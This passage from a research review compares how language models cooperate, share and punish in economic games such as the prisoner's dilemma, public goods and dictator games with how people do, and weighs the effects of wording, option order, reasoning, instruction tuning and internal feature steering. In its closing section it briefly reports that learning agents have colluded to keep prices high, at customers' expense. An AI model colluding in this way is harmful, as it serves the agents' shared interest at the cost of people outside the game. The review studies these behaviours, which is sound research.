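| **Reply** | Step-by-step reasoning, then a choice | A choice, with an optional reason |
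| **Screening** | Qwen rejected most replies with faulty logic | None for logic |
| **Options** | Letters assigned at random | Actions always in the same order |

The number of rounds is probably an important part of the explanation. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had to stress that there was only one round because the models otherwise tended to cooperate to influence later ones. SILICA did have later rounds. Qwen also cooperated every time in the 100-round experiment described earlier, where it had to answer with a single letter.

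The reply format may also matter. Llama's one-letter answers in the Barcelona games looked almost random, and step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated Qwen3-8B's cooperation in SILICA. But short replies can't fully explain Llama's 94% cooperation rate, because random answers would produce a rate of about 50%.

For Llama, the order of the actions explains much of the rest. Its cooperation in SILICA dropped to about 54% when Bin Tareaf reversed the order. Cera Palatsi and colleagues randomised whether A or B meant cooperation, to guard against a preference for one letter. However, all seven sets of rules in their published prompts list the payoffs for mutual cooperation first. If the rules for the other games did the same, a preference for the first option could still have affected the results.

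A researcher could separate these explanations by giving both models the same payoffs and varying the number of rounds, the reply format and the order of the actions. Two settings for each would require only eight conditions. Until someone does this, the finding that Llama plays like people covers only one-round games with a particular prompt and a second model checking Llama's reasoning.

### People also respond to wording

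Wording can also affect how people play, so sensitivity to it doesn't necessarily make an agent unlike them. *The Name of the Game* (2004) reports two experiments, one with American college students and one with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma of several rounds, called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". The name affected cooperation, both in the first round and overall, far more than people who predicted the participants' behaviour had expected. Participants' reputations did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected.

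A game's name can give players information about what to expect from each other, even though it doesn't change the payoffs. Someone who hears "Community Game" may reasonably think the other player is more likely to cooperate, and people tend to cooperate more when they expect cooperation. A model that cooperates more when the prompt uses moral language may be responding in a similar way. The effect of changing the language is harder to interpret, because a translation can carry different associations. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that switching between English and Vietnamese sometimes affected models' apparent strategies as much as switching to a different model.

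Bullet points and the order of two actions carry no such information. People may have small biases like these, but a 58-point swing from reversing two options would be very surprising in people who understood the payoffs. The direction of these effects also varies between models. Putting the persona in a table made Qwen2.5-7B contribute more to a public good but made GPT-5.2 less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, although the different games may explain part of the difference.

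Agents can also differ from people by responding too little to changes that matter. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found that models, like people, cooperated more when future interaction was possible, but that they applied such rules more rigidly than people do and adjusted less as the game changed. An agent whose cooperation depends on the order of the options but hardly on the payoffs would differ from people in both ways.

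Wording also causes a bigger statistical problem for simulations than for human experiments. If a layout makes some people slightly more cooperative and others slightly less, the effects partly cancel out in a large group. Copies of one model tend to share the same bias, so running more copies doesn't remove it. Researchers need to average over several wordings instead. If we average over both orders of the actions, Llama's cooperation rate in SILICA is about 74% and Qwen3-14B's is about 56%. Both are much closer to Bin Tareaf's human range of 20% to 50%, but still above it.

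## What the gaps reveal about agents' social dispositions

Averaging over several wordings gives a steadier cooperation rate for a game, but the rate describes only that game. A social disposition is a tendency to cooperate, reciprocate, share or punish that holds across games, wordings and partners. If a model has one, its behaviour in one situation should help predict what it does in another.

An agent's tendency can stay the same while its cooperation rate changes. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated after about 93% of its partners' cooperative moves and 5% of their defections. A model that follows this rule will cooperate in about 75% of rounds with partners who cooperate in 80%, but in only about 45% of rounds with partners who cooperate in 45%. Researchers should therefore check whether an agent's response rule is stable across partners, rather than its average cooperation rate.

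### Twenty-five models and 38 games

Affonso's 25 models came from seven developers, and the 38 games covered cooperation, coordination, competition, trust, fairness, negotiation, risk and strategic depth. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played against each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each.

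The models were fairly similar at coordinating, with scores between 0.62 and 0.85. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and changed a great deal between versions.

| Model line | Oldest version | Next version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google Gemini Flash** | 8.3% (2.0) | 28.5% (2.5) | 56.8% (3) |
| **OpenAI Mini** | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
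| **OpenAI Nano** | – | 15.1% (GPT-4.1) | 1.5% (GPT-5) |

Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, but this compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Comparing models of the same size still shows cooperation falling at OpenAI and rising at Google. These opposite trends are the study's firmest result because all eight models in the table had five trials per combination. The decline doesn't extend to every OpenAI model, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

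Affonso also concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose four frontier models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. The models' written reasoning was also more similar within a developer than between developers, but this difference disappeared without Anthropic's models.

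Even the Anthropic figures are uncertain. Opus 4.6's rate comes from 72 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 81%. Anthropic's two cheaper Haiku models cooperated only 39% to 40% of the time, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But the Haiku models also played other language models, some of which hardly ever cooperated, and the example above shows that different partners alone can produce a 30-point gap.

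The study gives mixed evidence of social dispositions. Trust, measured by how much a model hands to a partner who may return some of it, varied between models in much the same way as cooperation. But the more cooperative models did not demand a smaller share when models bargained with each other, so any disposition seems narrower than general kindness. Affonso randomised the letters and order of the options but did not run the planned cover stories and goal framings at scale, so the effect of wording is mostly untested. Developers have since released stronger models, and rates differ so much between versions that the old ones are a poor guide to the new.

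### Predicting behaviour in another game

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested prediction directly with three newer open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played a public goods game, a game about paying to avert a shared loss, and a game about using a resource that can run out. Games lasted one to five rounds, and the prompt included the rule that the model's scripted partner followed.

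The researchers assumed that a model values an outcome at

$$U = w_m\left[(1-a)X+aY\right]-w_q|X-Y|+w_eE$$

where *X* is the model's own earnings, *Y* the partner's earnings and *E* the effect on the environment. The three weights *w* measure how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of its concern for money that goes to the partner. The researchers estimated these preferences together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the last choice or choosing at random.

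Estimating both together matters because the same choice can have different causes. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.5 to the giver and gives 1 to the partner. If the partner's contribution is fixed, a model that cares only about earnings should contribute only if *a* is above one third. If the partner copies the model's previous contribution, even a completely selfish model should contribute in every round but the last, since losing 0.5 now brings 1 in the next round. Changing the partner's rule and the number of rounds therefore helps separate generosity from foresight.

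Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 short tests of their preferences, such as choosing between ways to divide money. Preferences estimated from these tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but preferences and decision habits estimated from one dilemma did help predict play in the others. Watching an agent play one dilemma is therefore a more reliable guide to how it will act in another than asking it isolated questions about sharing.

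This is some of the best evidence that models have something like a disposition, but much of the stability in their behaviour may come from the prompts. The researchers gave the models 24 personas, with instructions to value things such as their own earnings, equality or the environment. An agent told to be selfish in every game will probably behave selfishly in every game. The control condition, which had no such instructions, is a better guide to the models' own tendencies.

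*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) offers weaker evidence of stability, because it compares two versions of the centipede game rather than games as different as a prisoner's dilemma and an ultimatum game. In the centipede game, two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger share of the money. Behaviour varied more between models than between the two versions or between two kinds of prompt. GPT-5.1 was the most cooperative model and passed at every turn in one version.

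### What instruction tuning changes

Affonso can compare only finished models, which differ in their data, size and training. Teo's experiment with Qwen 2.5 isolates one stage of training by comparing base and instruction-tuned models from the same family.

Instruction-tuned models contributed more to the public good in both the first round and later rounds. Of the five settings Teo varied, instruction tuning had the strongest effect on first-round contributions. Its standardised effect was six times that of temperature, the next strongest. Teo suggests that the tuning gives a model a general expectation of cooperation, which it applies to the game.

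That is plausible, since developers train assistants to be helpful. However, a base model may respond to a game by continuing the text without treating it as a choice with consequences, so part of the difference could come from better understanding of the task. Other developers use different examples and ratings, so their instruction tuning may have a larger, smaller or even opposite effect.

### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

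In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models from four developers. Each model played six one-shot games 100 times. The table shows how often the models cooperated in two of the games and the average amount they gave away in the dictator game.

| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Dictator game |
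|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o / o1** | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking** | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| **DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1** | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking** | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the difference varied greatly. In the first three pairs, the reasoning model had also been trained differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest comparison because it is the same model with extended thinking off or on. With extended thinking on, its cooperation fell by only 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game.

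The effect on punishment was mixed. When a model could pay to punish someone who had treated a third party unfairly, o1 did so in 59% of trials and GPT-4o in 98%, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps. It cooperated 96% of the time without the steps and 33% of the time with 15 steps. GPT-4o had broken the decision into steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest. Such an instruction could lower cooperation by itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thinking longer.

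In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But o1 contributed more when playing with GPT-4o than with copies of itself, so it wasn't following a fixed rule to defect.

The dictator game results are also hard to reconcile with complete selfishness. A selfish dictator would give nothing, but the four reasoning models gave between 28% and 42%. That was less than the ordinary models gave but no less than people, who typically give 20% to 30%. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the reasoning models may have defected partly because they expected the other player to defect, a concern that doesn't arise in the dictator game.

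One-shot dilemmas can't show whether reasoning makes a model selfish or more responsive to payoffs, because defecting always earns more. Researchers also need games in which cooperating earns more. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a harmony game, like some of the games in the Barcelona experiment. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time. The newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, always cooperated.

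The same models also played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against two kinds of scripted partner. Generous partners rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections. Extortionate partners cooperated just enough to encourage cooperation they could exploit. The reasoning models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Overall, they cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, no less than the older models, which cooperated in 43% to 57%.

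de Melo and colleagues conclude that reasoning models rely more on the partner's strategy. Their figures for individual models support this only for Google. They used a measure, partial eta squared, of how much variation in cooperation the partner's strategy accounts for once the other factors are set aside. It rose from 0.32 to 0.86 between the two Gemini models, but hardly changed for Claude (0.96 to 0.95) or GPT (0.72 to 0.69). For people it was only 0.18, perhaps because people differ much more from each other than runs of one model do.

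A selfish player with good foresight would also cooperate in the harmony game and with a partner who rewards cooperation. The models' last moves with generous partners differed, as they did in Affonso's experiments. GPT-5.2 always defected, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, giving up 2 points whenever its partner cooperated too. So the newer models respond well to payoffs, but they don't all use that ability selfishly.

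The cause of the improvement is less clear. The newer models differ from the older ones in much more than reasoning, and they still did better than the older ones in the harmony game when the researchers reduced their thinking. They also had to explain every choice, which the older models did not in the main runs.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) offers further evidence against a general shift towards selfishness. Kumar and colleagues tested 41 open models in six games and scored the results from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the selfish equilibrium. Models trained to reason scored only 0.02 higher than others on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.11). By contrast, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded from fewer, older models that reasoning undermines cooperation.

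A more direct test would change only what the other player receives. Suppose that in a one-shot game, a model loses 2 points by cooperating and the other player gains 3. Raising the other player's gain to 30 would give a model that cares about that player a much stronger reason to cooperate, but a selfish model would have no reason to change its choice.

### Inside a model that gives

Researchers can also look for a disposition inside the model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. As the dictator in a dictator game, Llama gave away 46% of the money under a neutral prompt, 49% when the prompt called it generous and 22% when the prompt called it selfish.

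Zhang and colleagues compared the model's activity under the last two prompts and picked the 2,048 features that differed most, about one in 4,000. They kept the generous prompt but gave some features the values they had under the selfish one. Changing a group of features more active in multi-step reasoning lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Changing a group linked to quick associations lowered it by 1.0 point, and changing randomly chosen features from the rest of the set lowered it by 0.6.

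The researchers also combined the differences between generous and selfish activity into a single adjustment and applied it under neutral prompts. Behaviour in other games changed in the expected direction, including in both roles of the ultimatum game and in contributions to a public good. In the trust game, where a player invests money that a partner can multiply and return, the adjustment raised Llama's average investment from 16% to 43% of its money, and the reverse adjustment lowered it to 3%.

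When an adjustment to a model's internals works across games, that is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms in each. The adjustment may represent fairness more than altruism, because it raised both the offers Llama made and the smallest offer Llama would accept. An altruistic responder would have accepted smaller offers. The words most closely linked to the fairness features included "split" and "equal", which also fits a preference for equal division.

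The results don't show that Llama has one stable level of generosity. Without adjustment, it gave away 46% of its money as a dictator but invested only 16% in the trust game, whereas people usually give less than 30% as dictators and invest about half. To find the features, the researchers told the model to be generous or selfish, so the adjustment may partly act like a hidden version of that instruction. The adjustment hardly changed Llama's answers to three reasoning puzzles, but those puzzles have correct answers, which leaves less room for a general shift towards larger numbers.

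### From games to scientific teamwork

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether behaviour in games predicts performance in a more realistic task. Copies of a model formed four small teams that analysed data and wrote a scientific report, with each team passing its work to the next. The teams shared a budget for computing costs. The researchers ran 17,388 simulations on four tasks and scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

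The most consistent predictor of report scores was behaviour in a game where players withdraw resources from a common pool to improve their own work. The reward depends on every group producing enough, so withdrawing too little and draining the pool are both harmful. Models that withdrew more wrote reports that scored worse on all three measures.

Other forms of cooperation had mixed associations with the scores. Models that contributed more to their group in the public goods game wrote reports that scored higher for quality but lower for accuracy and completeness. Models that made more effort in a game where the lowest effort determines everyone's reward wrote more accurate but less complete reports. So a model's general level of cooperation is not enough to predict whether it will be a good teammate.

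These associations are also less certain than they might seem from the number of simulations. Each model has only one set of game scores, so the study has 41 independent profiles no matter how many reports each model writes. The statistical model does not account for unexplained differences in performance between language models, which probably makes the results look too precise. Two versions of the same resource game have large but opposite effects on report quality, which can happen when two predictors are closely related. Kumar and colleagues controlled for model size and scores on several ability tests, and they describe their results as associations, not causes. A convincing next step would be to predict the ranking of models left out of the original analysis.

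### Teo's theory of the missing deviation

In May 2026, Teo proposed a general explanation for the gap between people and language models. The theory divides a human choice into the classical solution, which a fully rational player would reach, and a deviation δ caused by people's limited ability to work that solution out:

$$y_{\text{human}}=y_{\text{classical}}+\delta \qquad\qquad y_{\text{model}}=y_{\text{classical}}$$

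In well-known games, the models' own δ should be close to zero, because they retrieve the classical solution and so avoid the mental limits that make people deviate from it. In unfamiliar games they can't retrieve a solution, so Teo expects them to deviate too, but differently from people.

The results from Li and Shirado are a simple test, because both games in the next table are very well known.

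| | Classical solution | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma** | 0% | About 37% | 0% (DeepSeek-R1) to 100% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| **Average gift in the dictator game** | 0% | 20% to 30% | 28% (DeepSeek-R1) to 50% (GPT-4o) |

DeepSeek-R1 fits the theory in the prisoner's dilemma, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet deviates from the classical solution far more than people do. In the dictator game, the theory predicts giving nothing, and no model comes close to that. The theory also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 in Teo's survey and several models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* cooperated more than people did.

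Teo allows for classical benchmarks other than the Nash equilibrium, including some that assume players reason only a few steps ahead. These alternatives can't correct the theory's prediction for the dictator game, because there is no opponent to anticipate and a self-interested player keeps everything at any depth of reasoning.

A model that retrieves answers from its training text may not give the classical solution either, because that text also contains human results. Teo treats human-like answers as retrieval when a prompt encourages them, but many models share and cooperate without that encouragement. In a June experiment, Teo found that instruction tuning raises contributions, which suggests that this training adds a further deviation from the classical solution.

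A weaker version of the theory, in which models deviate from the classical solution for different reasons than people do, is more plausible. Teo proposed checking whether deviations depend on the situation, lean in a predictable direction, build on earlier rounds and persist after rewording. Some models react strongly to the order of two options, which is a good reason to think their deviations are unlike people's. But the weaker version no longer predicts whether a model will cooperate more or less than people do, so it explains much less.

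### Human-like and desirable behaviour

A human-like agent can be a bad partner. Many people free-ride and some punish contributors, so a population of agents that matched people exactly would include agents that do the same.

Agents that stand in for human participants need to reproduce people's unpleasant behaviour, because leaving it out makes forecasts less accurate. For example, a city might want to forecast whether a shared garden would succeed if residents could fine each other for not contributing. A simulation with agents that never take revenge or punish contributors might show the garden succeeding when it would fail with real residents.

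Human-like behaviour may also be desirable when an agent acts for a particular person, who may want it to choose as they would. But the agent then needs to match that person rather than the human average. An agent that defects as often as a typical student would poorly serve someone who always contributes.

The case for aiming at desirable behaviour is stronger for agents that interact with people. The human average reflects what people did under certain rules, and there is no reason for agents to reproduce their free riding or spite. de Melo and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a point of reference, not as a standard of success.

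Maximum cooperation is not always desirable. In a public goods game, an agent that keeps contributing its user's tokens when nobody else does enriches the free riders at its user's expense. An agent that starts by contributing and continues only while others do would limit that loss, and a group of such agents would still get the full benefit of cooperating.

Cooperation inside a game can also harm people outside it. Affonso notes that simple learning agents have learned to keep prices high together without being told to. In a pricing game between two shops, this would count as cooperation, but their customers would pay more. Anyone who trains agents to cooperate therefore has to decide whose interests count, and can't use the human benchmark to settle that.
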